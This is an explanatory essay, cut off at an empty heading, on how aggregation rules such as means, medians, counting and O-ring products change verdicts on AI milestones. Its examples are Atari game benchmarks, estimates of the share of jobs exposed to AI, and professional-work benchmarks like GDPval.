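# How aggregation rules decide whether an AI milestone counts as reached

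## How many scores become one verdict

An AI milestone is a level of ability that people are prepared to say a system has reached, such as matching human professionals, being able to do half of a country's jobs, or being dangerous enough to need special precautions. No single test covers anything so broad, so researchers run many tests and combine the results into a single number or verdict, called a composite measure. Each test, task or domain score that goes into it is a component. The aggregation rule is the procedure that turns the components into one number, a ranking or a yes-or-no answer. Two rules can give different answers about whether a milestone has been reached, even when they are applied to identical results.

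Much of the theory comes from outside AI. International bodies have long combined indicators into a single index to rank countries by competitiveness or innovation. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites a review of more than 160 such indices. Statisticians disagree about whether to build them at all. Some would publish just the separate indicators because they consider the weighting arbitrary, while others think that only a single figure gets the attention of the press and policymakers.

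In a hypothetical example, a system takes six tests, each scored so that 0 matches random guessing and 100 matches a typical human professional.

| Test | Domain | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Language | 210 |
| Summarising | Language | 130 |
| Letter writing | Language | 112 |
| Word problems | Reasoning | 90 |
| Logic puzzles | Reasoning | 78 |
| Route planning | Planning | 10 |

Has the system reached human level? The arithmetic mean is 105, so yes. The median, halfway between the two middle scores, is 101, so yes again, but only just. A majority would need four scores of 100 or more and there are three, so no. The minimum is 10, and by that standard the system is nowhere near. Even the agreement between mean and median is luck: with 170 for translation instead of 210, the mean drops to 98 and the median stays where it was. (With an odd number of tests the median and the majority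 cannot disagree at the same cut-off, because the median reaches it exactly when more than half the scores do.)

Other decisions come before the rule, starting with which components to include. Giving language three tests and planning one was a choice. A very easy seventh test would raise the mean, and an impossible one would always set the minimum. Components can also overlap. The OECD handbook discusses an index of electronic business that included both the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website, which had a correlation of 0.88. Including both may count one thing twice, but the handbook does not recommend cutting the weight of every correlated pair, since the two may still measure different things.

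A weight is the share of influence that a component has on the result, and treating all tests equally is also a choice of weights. In the table, equal weighting gives language half the total weight. If the tester instead averages within each domain and then across the three domains, language comes to 151, reasoning to 84 and planning to 10, for an overall mean of 82. The verdict changes from yes to no, although every score is the same. The difference is the granularity, the size of the unit that counts as one. *EvalResearchBench* (2026), a study of evaluations designed by AI agents, reports its results with equal weight per benchmark and with equal weight per domain, because the two answer different questions. Anyone who scores general intelligence by cognitive domain faces the same choice.

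The verdict also depends on the cut-off, the lowest score that counts as a pass. If the cut-off is 75 instead of 100, five of the six tests pass and the majority rule gives a yes. Raising the human baseline, the human result used for comparison, makes passing harder. If the testers replace typical professionals with experts who score twice as high, every number in the table halves, the mean falls to about 52, and only translation still passes.

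### The formulas

Let s₁ to sₙ be the scores on n components, and w₁ to wₙ their weights, none of them negative and all together summing to 1. The weighted mean is

M = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

and it becomes the ordinary arithmetic mean when every weight is 1/n. The generalized mean adds one parameter, p, and needs scores above zero:

M(p) = (w₁s₁ᵖ + w₂s₂ᵖ + … + wₙsₙᵖ)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the weighted mean again. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean (with equal weights, the n-th root of the product of the scores), and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. The result approaches the lowest score as p decreases without limit and the highest as p increases without limit. For the invented system, with equal weights, the harmonic mean is 41, the geometric mean 77 and the arithmetic mean 105. Other choices of p can give any figure between 10 and 210.

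A counting rule ignores averages. It needs a cut-off c and a number k, and the verdict is yes when

at least k of the n scores satisfy sᵢ ≥ c.

With k = 1 the rule is "any", with k = n it is "all", and with k just above n/2 it is "majority". The "all" rule is equivalent to requiring the lowest score to reach c.

In practice, these rules differ in how far a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another. A rule that allows this is compensatory. With equal weights, ten more points in translation raise the arithmetic mean as much as ten more in planning. The geometric mean responds to proportional changes, so raising planning from 10 to 20 helps as much as raising translation from 210 to 420. Low scores reduce the geometric mean more, but high scores elsewhere can still make up for them. Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni (2024) point out that every generalized mean behaves like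 an arithmetic mean of transformed scores and compensates just as freely on the transformed scale. Index builders often overlook the OECD handbook's resulting warning that, in both linear and geometric averages, a weight sets the rate at which one component trades off against another, whatever its author meant it to express about their importance.

*ATLAS* (2026), a test suite for models that read very long texts, uses the harmonic mean so that a model with uneven scores cannot earn a high overall score. Its example is a model that scores 90, 90 and 30 on three categories, which gives an arithmetic mean of 70 and a harmonic mean of 54 (*ATLAS* prints 50.6, which does not follow from its own formula). Switching to an arithmetic or geometric mean hardly changed the ranking of 26 models. The choice of mean can still decide whether a model reaches a milestone, since with a cut-off of 60 the example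 model would pass under the arithmetic mean but fail under the harmonic mean.

Zeros need separate treatment, because a single zero makes a geometric mean zero. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which rates how economically organisations use AI models, replaces very low values with a floor of one billionth. The size of the floor also affects the composite. If two of three metrics are 1 and the third is zero, a floor of one billionth gives a composite of 0.001, while a floor of one hundredth would give 0.22.

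Under a non-compensatory rule, a high score on one component cannot make up for a failure on another. The simplest example is taking the minimum score. Median and majority rules are only partly non-compensatory: a very high score counts no more than a bare pass, but a system can fail completely on almost half the components without affecting the result. In *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of AI models that use software tools for financial work, one model's nine metrics have a mean of 0.788 and a median of 0.828. If the worst metric fell from 0.530 to zero, the mean would drop to 0.729 and the median would not change. *FinTrace* counts this as robustness, which is right for ranking models on noisy metrics, but it is a defect when the question is whether a system can do everything a professional does. The same property also means, as *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) shows, that improving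 a score helps a model's median rank only where the score crosses a particular threshold.

### Atari games, 2015 to 2020

All of these choices turn up in an episode that is now closed. In 2015 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an agent called DQN (deep Q-network) that learned video games for the Atari 2600 console from the screen image and the score. One algorithm with one group of settings learned each of 49 games separately. To make the games comparable, the researchers converted each score to a percentage:

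100 × (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

*From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) announced that DQN performed at more than 75 percent of a professional games tester's level in more than half the games. The count was 29 of 49, and on that basis DeepMind called the agent comparable to a professional.

Daley and Amato (2021) reprint all 49 results in *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware*, so anyone can recount. DQN passes a majority of the games at any cut-off up to the median score of 93.5 percent, so the claim did not depend on choosing 75 percent. A cut-off below 100 percent is defensible for the word "comparable". At 100 percent DQN passes only 23 games, so the results would not have supported "better than a professional in most games".

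DQN's mean score was far more favorable, at 241 percent in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015). Three games (Video Pinball, Boxing and Breakout) account for 114 of those percentage points. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) calls the mean unreliable for this reason and singles out Video Pinball. At the other end, DQN scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player may need hundreds of correct moves before the first reward. The conditions of play also affected the results. When each attempt began from a position in a human expert's game and ran for up to 30 minutes, DQN's mean was 122 percent and its median was 47.5 percent.

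Five years later DeepMind announced Agent57, the first agent to beat the human baseline on all 57 games of an enlarged set. The table compares it with DQN and with MuZero, which DeepMind had published the year before. The figures for Agent57 and MuZero come from *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020). The capped mean counts scores above 100 as 100 and scores below 0 as 0. DQN's capped mean is calculated from the results that Daley and Amato reprint.

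| | DQN, 49 games | MuZero, 57 games | Agent57, 57 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 241% | 5,662% | 4,766% |
| Median | 93.5% | 2,382% | 1,933% |
| Games above the human baseline | 23 | 51 | 57 |
| Minimum | 0% | 0.03% or less | above 100% |
| Capped mean | 72% | 89.9% | 100% |

MuZero beats Agent57 on both the mean and the median. Among the six agents compared, Agent57 ranks third on the mean and fourth on the median. It ranks first on the number of games above the human benchmark, the minimum score and the capped mean, which can reach 100 percent only if every game does. MuZero scored 27,469 percent in Beam Rider and no better than random play in Venture, but in an ordinary average the Beam Rider score far more than offsets the Venture score.

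DeepMind defended its choice of rule with an invented example. In the blog post announcing the result, Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues (2020) imagine agent A, which scores 500 percent on eight tasks, 200 percent on four and zero on eight, and agent B, which scores 150 percent on all twenty. Agent A has the higher mean (240 against 150) and median (200 against 150), although B is plainly more general. A would also satisfy a majority rule, since it passes twelve of the twenty tasks. The post recommends looking at the 5th percentile, roughly the level of the worst few games. On that measure, Agent57 scored 117 percent and MuZero 0.03 percent.

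The human baseline is weaker. The tester had about two hours of practice per game and played episodes of at most five minutes. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) replaced the tester's score with the world record in each of 58 games. Record holders, some of whom had played for hours, scored a median of about 4,400 percent on the tester's scale. Rainbow, an agent that combined six improvements to DQN, had a median of about 200 percent against the tester and 4.2 percent against the records, and it beat the record in two games. The tester is a reasonable baseline for a competent person new to the game, and the record for the best performance anyone has registered, but "superhuman" fits only a win over the record.

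A rule that requires success on "all" tests also depends on which tests are listed. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers estimated when a machine would outperform professional testers on "all Atari games". In *Atari early*, Grace (2020) asked whether Agent57 had met that description with 57 of several hundred games. She thought it more likely than not that the task had become feasible, largely because the benchmark's designers had drawn 50 of the games at random from the 123 that qualified. MIT Technology Review, covering the same result, described the agent in its headline as still not versatile enough.

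These games stopped being a test of the most advanced AI long ago. Agent57 needed 78 billion frames of play to pass the human baseline in its last remaining game, Skiing. Researchers soon turned to reaching the same level with less training, the subject of *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022). *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) still uses all 57 games, but to compare training algorithms with one another.

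### Who gains from which answer

Someone who is free to choose the rule may already know which verdict it will give. Motivated reporting means choosing what to measure, combine or publish because of the verdict that results. It can happen even when every number is accurate, and the person doing it may sincerely believe the chosen rule is best.

People can have an interest in whether a milestone is declared reached. A company that declares one reached gets publicity, customers and perhaps investors. But if a company's own safety policy requires costly precautions once a danger threshold is reached, the company gains from finding that it has not been. A commentator who has said for years that machines would not manage the task also gains from a negative verdict, and can defend that view by choosing a harder baseline or adding a component that the system fails. The OECD handbook lists misuse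 "to support a desired policy" among the drawbacks of composite indices. It also observes that countries with low scores prefer linear to geometric averages, since a linear average lets them make up for a weak area more easily.

It is easier to show that a rule favors a result than to show that someone chose it for that reason. DeepMind's 2020 rule gave first place to an agent that would have come third on the mean. But the argument for looking at the worst games holds whichever agent wins, and "all 57" is a much stricter demand than the majority at 75 percent that DeepMind had used in 2015. Similarly, Toromanoff and colleagues had a good reason to use world records as their baseline, but a critic who simply wanted the answer "no" would have picked the same one. An outsider can rarely tell from the verdict alone why someone chose a rule, but can apply another rule to the same results if the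 developer has published the score for every component, as DeepMind did for both agents.

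## What share of jobs is exposed to AI

The best-known estimate of how many jobs machines could do comes from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), which put 47 percent of US employment at high risk of computerization. Other economists applied different rules to the same published judgments and got 9 percent and 14 percent. All three figures rest on 70 yes-or-no labels from a workshop at Oxford University.

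More recent studies measure exposure instead of risk. An occupation is exposed to AI to the extent that AI could do its tasks or help people do them much faster. Workers in an exposed occupation may or may not lose their jobs. To calculate the share of jobs exposed, researchers must decide what unit to score, how to weight different kinds of exposure, and how much exposure is enough for a job to count as exposed.

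### Occupations and individual workers

Frey and Osborne used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks of each occupation and the skills it requires. With a group of machine learning researchers, they picked 70 occupations they felt sure about and labeled each 1 or 0. A 1 meant that computer-controlled equipment of the time could do every task in the occupation, given enough data. The labels therefore followed an "all" rule, the strictest possible. They then trained a statistical model to predict the labels from nine O*NET ratings of abilities that were hard to automate, such as manual dexterity, originality and negotiation. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being computerizable. Occupations above 0.7 counted as high risk and those below 0.3 as low risk, which put 47 percent of employment in the high band, 19 percent in the middle and 33 percent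 in the low one. A single cut-off at 0.3 would have classed 66 percent of employment as high risk.

This method gives every worker in an occupation the same score. Bookkeeping clerks got 98 percent, so every bookkeeping clerk in the country counted as high risk.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, kept the 70 percent cut-off but applied it to individual workers' jobs instead of whole occupations. They used an international survey in which people report what they do at work. They gave each American in the survey the 2013 score for his or her occupation, but because the survey records only broad occupational groups, people got several candidate scores. Then they fitted a regression that predicts the score from the tasks people report, along with education, sex, income, firm size and other characteristics. They gave more weight to the candidate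 scores closest to the prediction, fitted the regression again, and repeated this until the weights stopped changing. Cooperating with colleagues and influencing other people lowered the predicted score, while selling, exchanging information and working with the hands raised it. Finally, they counted the workers whose predicted score was at least 70 percent.

Arntz and colleagues estimated the share of exposed jobs at 9 percent in the United States and 9 percent on average across 21 countries, ranging from 6 percent in Korea to 12 percent in Austria. Their estimate for Germany was also 12 percent, whereas economists who had applied the American occupation scores directly to Germany had arrived at 59 percent.

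Scoring individual workers instead of whole occupations can lower the number counted as high-risk. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers and a score of 75. If every worker gets the occupation's score, all 100 are at high risk. But if the half who deal with customers all day score 60 and the half who never do score 90, the average is still 75 and only 50 workers are above the cut-off. Individual scores can also raise the count. In an occupation with a score of 65, nobody counts at first, but half the workers do if their individual scores are 50 and 80. In the 2013 data, 47 percent of workers started above the cut-off and only 19 percent in the band below it, so the high-risk share had more room to fall than to rise.

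Variation among workers in the same occupation cannot explain the fall from 47 to 9 percent unless the occupations' average scores also fall. Arntz and colleagues point out that only 24 percent of bookkeeping clerks do their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. But if the clerks' individual scores averaged 98 percent, at most one clerk in fifteen could be below the high-risk threshold of 70, even if everyone else scored 100. For retail salespeople, who scored 92 percent and of whom only 4 percent work without either, the limit is about one in four.

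There is a good case for lowering the share of jobs counted as high risk, because a label of 1 was supposed to mean that machines could do every task, and most clerks have tasks that involve other people. But the regression itself causes some of the drop. If two workers give identical survey answers and their occupations score 95 and 15, the regression predicts about 55 for both, so the worker in the higher-scoring occupation no longer counts as high risk. This happens whether or not the work varies within either occupation.

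Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, doubted that variation within occupations mattered so much. They argued that a cashier's job is essentially the same everywhere, and that where tasks do differ, companies will simplify them to suit the machine, as farms did for the tractor. They also objected to including sex, education and income in the regression, which makes a female taxi driver with a doctorate appear safer from self-driving cars than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. They are clearly right about this, because whether a machine can drive a taxi doesn't depend on who drove it before.

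A later OECD study again scored individual jobs but dropped the demographic inputs. It covered 32 countries and put 14 percent of jobs at high risk, according to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018). Much of the difference between this figure and the 2013 estimate of 47 percent comes from the cut-off for high risk, which was 70 percent. According to Osborne and Frey, the OECD found that another 32 percent of jobs had a risk between 50 and 70 percent, and that the median job had a risk of 48 percent. With a cut-off of 50 percent, the OECD figure rises to 46 percent. The 2013 figure at that cut-off must be between 47 and 66 percent, so the gap shrinks from 33 points to between 1 and about 20. Some of the remaining gap comes from comparing 32 countries with one.

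It is still unclear which figure is right, because none of the three studies has evidence about automation beyond the 70 labels. Osborne and Frey defend their model by arguing that it predicts labels left out of its training better than the OECD's does. That test measures agreement with the workshop's experts, whose judgments Osborne and Frey do not always accept. The experts thought waiters were safe, the model predicted otherwise, and Osborne and Frey consider the model vindicated because a restaurant chain without waiters opened in 2016. The chain shows that a restaurant can operate without waiters, which is not quite the same as a machine doing a waiter's job.

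### A label for every task

Ten years after the workshop, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, took the judgment itself down to the level of the task. They asked whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a worker needs for a task without lowering the quality. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, labeled all 19,265 tasks in O*NET. Human annotators labeled the database's 2,087 broader work activities and some of the tasks. There were three labels:

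- E0: an LLM would not halve the time, or the result would be worse.
- E1: an LLM in an ordinary chat window could halve the time.
- E2: the LLM alone could not, but software built on top of it could.

The researchers call the 50 percent requirement "somewhat arbitrary" and chose it partly because annotators could understand it easily. An occupation's exposure is then

exposure = (share of tasks with E1) + v × (share of tasks with E2)

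where v is the weight on tasks that need extra software. Eloundou and colleagues calculate the total with v at 0, 0.5 and 1 and call the results α, β and ζ (alpha, beta and zeta). The table uses the human labels. Two of its entries, ζ for interpreters and α for writers, follow from the other two totals by arithmetic.

| | α (v = 0) | β (v = 0.5) | ζ (v = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | 76.5% | 82.4% | 88.3% |
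| Writers and authors | 65% | 82.5% | 100% |
| Average for occupations that usually need a bachelor's degree | 23% | 47% | 71% |
| Workers in occupations at half or more | 3% | 19% | 49% |
| Occupations at half or more | 2.3% | 21.6% | 47.3% |

For interpreters, β is 5.9 points higher than α. Because β counts E2 tasks at half weight, they make up 11.8 percent of all tasks, and ζ is 88.3 percent. These percentages would fit an occupation with 17 tasks, of which 13 were E1, two were E2 and two were E0. Suppose that all the tasks originally took the same time and that each exposed task now takes half as long. An interpreter with the extra software would then need 56 percent of the old working time, which is a large saving but much less than automating 88 percent of the work.

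Interpreters pass the halfway mark on any of the totals, since most of their exposure is E1. The weight v matters far more where E2 dominates, as it does for graphic designers, database administrators and cost estimators, all in the third-row group. Across the whole workforce, the share of people in occupations with a total of half or more goes from 3 percent to 49 percent as v rises, even though the labels stay the same. The abstract of the later version of *GPTs are GPTs*, published in *Science* (2024), gives corresponding figures of 1.8 percent of jobs with simple interfaces and just over 46 percent with current and likely future software.

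The two most prominent figures in the 2023 version both use β. About 80 percent of workers are in occupations that score at least 10 percent, and about 19 percent are in occupations that score at least 50 percent. The two figures differ only because of the cut-off. Eloundou and colleagues describe these workers as having at least 10 or 50 percent of their tasks affected, but β is not a share of tasks, because it counts each E2 task as half. An occupation in which every task is E2 has a β of exactly 50 percent. Based on the same labels, 49 percent of workers could see half or more of their tasks sped up, with or without extra software.

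The half weight is a convention that stands for the investment extra software requires, not an estimate of its cost, and it is now out of date. The instructions to annotators describe a model that can take in 2,000 words and lacks recent facts, and they list summarizing longer documents and looking things up online as examples of tasks that need extra software. Ordinary chatbots now do both. Many tasks that were E2 in 2023 would be E1 today under the same wording, so a sensible total would be closer to ζ. The old scores are still widely used, and Cohere (2026), an AI company, traces how the scores' limits of time and place compound when analysts use them in policy work.

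Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) is an example of such reuse. It finds no potential for AI in 29 percent of jobs, and potential in less than half the activities in another 29 percent. That leaves 42 percent of jobs with potential for AI in at least half their activities. The report describes these as activities that AI could "automate", but E1 and E2 mean only that a person with AI could do them twice as fast.

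Eloundou and colleagues got much the same results whether they gave O*NET's core tasks twice the weight of supplemental tasks or the same weight. Weighting tasks by importance also changed little overall, though leaving importance out produced some odd results, such as a fairly high score for barbers.

Using these labels, a commentator could accurately quote 3, 19, 49 or 80 percent of workers, depending on whether they wanted to calm or alarm people. Three of the four researchers had posts at OpenAI, which might benefit from a large number. They put the 80 percent first in their abstract, but the figure they gave alongside it was 19 percent when their labels would have supported 49, so it is hard to accuse them of picking the largest number available.

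### Exposure in the records of AI companies

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), who work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, proposed a measure called observed exposure in *Labor market impacts of AI*. It combines labels of what AI could do with records of what people ask Claude to do. A task counts as covered if an LLM could in theory speed it up and Anthropic's records contain enough work-related use of Claude for it. Covered tasks get full weight when the use is automated, meaning Claude does the task, and half weight when it is augmentative, meaning a person does the task with Claude's help. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

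Suppose a job has three tasks. The first takes 50 percent of working time and is automated, the second takes 30 percent and is done with Claude's help, and the third takes 20 percent and never appears in the records. If assisted work counts half as much as automated work, observed exposure is 50 + 15 + 0 = 65 percent. It would be 80 percent if assisted work counted fully and 50 percent if it didn't count at all. It would also be 50 percent if assisted work still counted half but the three tasks were weighted equally instead of by time.

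For computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure is 94 percent under the 2023 labels, and observed exposure is 33 percent. Anthropic concludes that AI is far from reaching its theoretical capability. Part of the gap is a real difference between what AI could do and what people use it for. For example, the 2023 labels rate authorizing drug refills as fully exposed, but Claude's records contained no sign of it, perhaps because of legal or software obstacles. The rule for calculating observed exposure also contributes to the gap. It gives half weight to tasks in which people stay involved, so if programmers used Claude for every task and always stayed involved, their observed exposure would be 50 percent. The rule also doesn't count work that people do with a competitor's model.

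For each additional 10 points of observed exposure, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 0.6 points less job growth between 2024 and 2034. Massenkoff and McCrory found no such relationship for the 2023 labels alone. They call the relationship with observed exposure slight validation of their measure, but it compares the measure with another forecast, not with past job losses.

Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, suspected that the usage records reflect Claude's customers as much as they reflect occupations. Computer and mathematical workers are 3.4 percent of US employment, but their kind of work accounts for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of the traffic from businesses. Food preparation workers are 8.8 percent of employment, but their kind of work accounts for only 0.7 percent of conversations. When Yin and Ogut reweighted the usage data to match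 the actual workforce, the association between exposure and projected job growth fell by 45 percent, from 0.70 to 0.38 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure. Their estimate of the effect of exposure on employment since 2022 changed sign when they switched from Claude's consumer records to its business records, although the company, the family of models and the task labels were the same.

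Two other comparisons test how well the theoretical indices match recorded use. *AI Exposure vs. Realized AI Usage* (Adhikari, 2026) compares seven indices with records of Claude use for 586 occupations. The rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the occupations, were between 0.49 and 0.64. The ordinary correlations, which also depend on the size of the differences, were between 0.22 and 0.36. They were lower mainly because use is concentrated, with the most exposed tenth of occupations accounting for about 45 percent of it. The indices can be a fair guide to which of two occupations uses AI more, but calculating the share of jobs above a cut-off also requires accurate levels, which they predict much less well.

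British data are thinner. *Comparing Theoretical and Observed AI Exposure* (Coverdale, 2026) found a rank correlation of 0.43 between the two measures across 15 occupational groups, with a 95 percent interval from −0.08 to 0.75, so there may be no relationship. Dropping farming, fishing and forestry, a tiny group among British users of Claude, raised the correlation to 0.59. Legal work ranked first in theoretical exposure but well down the list in recorded use. British lawyers may be slow to adopt AI, or they may be using Microsoft's Copilot, which does not appear in Anthropic's records.

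Agreement among the theoretical indices is not strong evidence that they measure exposure to AI. *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, 2026) found a correlation of 0.86 between the GPT-4 labels and an older index built from people's ratings of how AI applications relate to human abilities. But both correlate strongly with a measure of how much mental ability an occupation requires (0.70 and 0.85). A third index, which matches the text of AI patents to job tasks, has almost no correlation with either of the first two. So the first two may agree mostly about which jobs involve desk work.

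### The model that does the rating

Many studies now use an LLM to label tasks. Eloundou and colleagues had already compared GPT-4's labels with those of their human annotators and reported high agreement. The two agreed on whether a task is E1 for 81 percent of tasks. However, each labeled only about 15 percent of tasks E1, and two raters who assigned the label at random at that rate would agree about 75 percent of the time. The labels differed widely for some occupations, such as mathematicians, where GPT-4 labeled every task E1 and the human labels imply at most 56 percent. For occupations that usually need a bachelor's degree, the average β is 47 percent with human labels and 51 percent with GPT-4's, so the choice of labels determines whether the group is above 50 percent.

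Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, repeated the exercise with three newer models, using the same instructions and task descriptions. Agreement was as low as 57 percent. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* lists the raters as the original GPT-4, GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5. Depending on the rater, 14 to 51 percent of the average job's tasks were exposed, and 3 to 51 percent of occupations were at high risk.

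The average differs by a factor of 3.6 and the share at high risk by a factor of about 17. A cut-off magnifies disagreement when many occupations lie close to it. If one rater gives an occupation 45 percent and another gives it 55, the average hardly changes, but with a cut-off of 50 percent, the occupation counts as high risk only under the second rating.

The share of occupations with high exposure is easy to confuse with average exposure. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin describes the range from 14 to 51 percent as the share of occupations with high exposure. These figures must be average exposure, because 51 divided by 14 gives the 3.6-fold difference in means that Yin and colleagues report.

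According to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*, GPT-4 rated economists' exposure at 10 percent, GPT-5 at just over 50 percent and Claude at 80 percent. Progress in AI may explain part of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but it does not explain why models from the same year disagree. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 rated them much lower. The instructions also describe a fixed, old model, so a rater that followed them exactly would not raise its scores because its own abilities had improved. Northwestern University quotes the researchers' warning that running the old instructions on a new model introduces a systematic bias, and that the whole approach is circular because the technology is used to measure its own reach.

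The choice of rater can determine the conclusion of a study that uses the scores. In the county-level analysis by Yin and colleagues, higher exposure was associated with a significant loss of employment under one model's ratings and with a small, insignificant gain under another's. They recommend that researchers report results from several models. That seems right, although a reader who wants one number will then average the ratings or take the median, which is another aggregation rule. Using several models also would not help if they all shared the same bias.

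### When one task holds up the rest

All of these measures except the 2013 labels add up tasks. A job with nine exposed tasks and one unexposed task counts as 90 percent exposed, regardless of which task is unexposed. This rule is compensatory, as the previous section used the term, and economists have good reasons to doubt that jobs work that way.

The main alternative to averaging is the O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In this model the tasks of a job multiply, so poor work on one lowers the value of the others. Let x₁ to xₙ be the degree to which AI can do each of n tasks, from 0 to 1. The additive score is (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n and the O-ring score is x₁ × … × xₙ. With nine tasks at 1 and the tenth at 0, the additive score is 0.9 and the O-ring score is 0, because a single zero makes the product zero, as it does in a geometric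 mean. Gans and Goldfarb applied the idea to AI in a 2025 paper called *O-Ring Automation*. As Anthropic summarizes it, if jobs work this way, effects on employment might appear only once AI has reached every task to some degree.

The share of occupations counted as exposed depends heavily on the aggregation rule, as the human labels of 2023 show. Almost every occupation counts under an "any" rule, which requires only one exposed task. Eloundou and colleagues list just 34 occupations, among them dishwashers and stonemasons, in which neither the humans nor GPT-4 found any. With extra software included, 47.3 percent of occupations have at least half their tasks exposed. If every task must be exposed, an "all" rule that the O-ring argument would require, only 15 of roughly a thousand occupations count by the human labels and 86 by GPT-4's.

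Frey and Osborne also required that machines be able to do every task, but they still put the exposed share at 47 percent of employment. Part of the difference is that they considered robots as well as software. They also judged whole occupations and then extrapolated from nine general ratings, and it is probably easier to call bookkeeping automatable than to call every task a bookkeeper does automatable.

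Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks must come before others, and that if a list of separate tasks misrepresents how most work gets done, "our exposure analysis would largely be invalidated". Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* says that exposure scores depend on the assumptions used to split jobs into tasks. Those assumptions matter a great deal under an "all" rule, because splitting one task into three gives a job two more chances to fail. Order may matter too. Cohere describes research in which the sequence of exposed tasks, and whether they were adjacent, mattered as much as their share and changed which occupations looked most at risk.

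The share of exposed tasks still matters under the O-ring model. Suppose that AI completely takes over nine of ten equally long tasks. The worker can now spend all day on the tenth, and one person can do what used to take ten. The occupation survives, but the employer needs fewer people unless customers want much more of its product. If the remaining task requires real expertise, those who stay may also be better paid. Hampole and colleagues (2025), whom Anthropic cites, found that higher average exposure reduces the demand for labor, but concentration of the exposure in a few tasks counteracts the effect. Massenkoff and McCrory used average exposure for simplicity and compared the most exposed quarter of workers with those who had none. That comparison is reasonable for detecting an effect, but it can't measure what share of jobs is exposed, because the top quarter is always 25 percent.

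Defenders of exposure measures reply that the measures were never meant to forecast job losses. Eloundou and colleagues count work as exposed whether AI would take it over or assist with it, and they make no prediction about timing. Osborne and Frey write that their 47 percent figure "wasn't even a prediction", only an estimate of what was technically possible. Arntz and colleagues say their much lower figure isn't a forecast of job losses either, because companies adopt technology slowly, workers switch to other tasks, and new technology creates jobs.

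The reply that exposure is not a forecast fits the 2023 study better than the 2013 one. Frey and Osborne wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs would actually disappear. But they also wrote that "the probability axis can be seen as a rough timeline", and that machines were likely to replace high-probability occupations relatively soon, over perhaps a decade or two. Readers therefore had some reason to take 47 percent as a forecast. If exposure is not a forecast, the O-ring objection doesn't affect a statement like "LLMs could speed up about half of all tasks", which needs no cut-off for whole jobs. It does count against "half of all jobs are exposed" when that is meant to imply that half of all jobs are in danger.

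So far, employment data give limited support to the alarming reading. Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers up to early 2026. They did find that people aged 22 to 25 were starting new jobs in exposed occupations at a rate about 14 percent lower than in 2022, but they describe this result as barely significant. They also cite a similar earlier exercise that classed roughly a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to offshoring. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs had grown at a healthy rate.

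## Whether AI work is as good as a professional's

Exposure scores come from people or models reading task descriptions. A more direct approach is to have an AI do a piece of professional work and compare the result with a professional's. Two tests do this, and their results for GPT-5.2 differ widely. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that the model matched or beat professionals in 70.9 percent of comparisons on GDPval, a test that OpenAI built. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reports that it matched or beat them in 2.5 percent of projects on the Remote Labor Index, a test by the center and the data company Scale AI.

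### Single deliverables, judged blind

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the largest total wages, provided that at least 60 percent of the occupation's tasks are digital. The 44 occupations range from software developers and lawyers to nurses and concierges. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. Each task requires a deliverable such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a short video, and often comes with reference files. Most require a single file. An expert needs about seven hours per task on average. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published results use 220, five per occupation.

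The graders work in the same occupation. They see the request and the unlabeled deliverables, rank them, and spend more than an hour on each comparison. Every model attempts each task three times and three graders judge each attempt, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. The headline score is the share of comparisons the model wins or ties. The blinding is imperfect because models have recognizable styles, and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

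Two graders of the same deliverable agree 71 percent of the time, if we count it as half an agreement when one calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Graders who picked winners at random and never called a tie would agree 50 percent of the time. A single comparison is therefore weak evidence, and the score depends on averaging many of them.

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first with 47.6 percent. Patwardhan and colleagues also write that models matched or beat the experts in just over half the tasks. Both statements can be true if the second counts tasks instead of comparisons. Suppose a model wins five of nine comparisons on each of two tasks and none of nine on a third. It has won 37 percent of the comparisons but, by majority vote, two of the three tasks.

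### What a tie is worth

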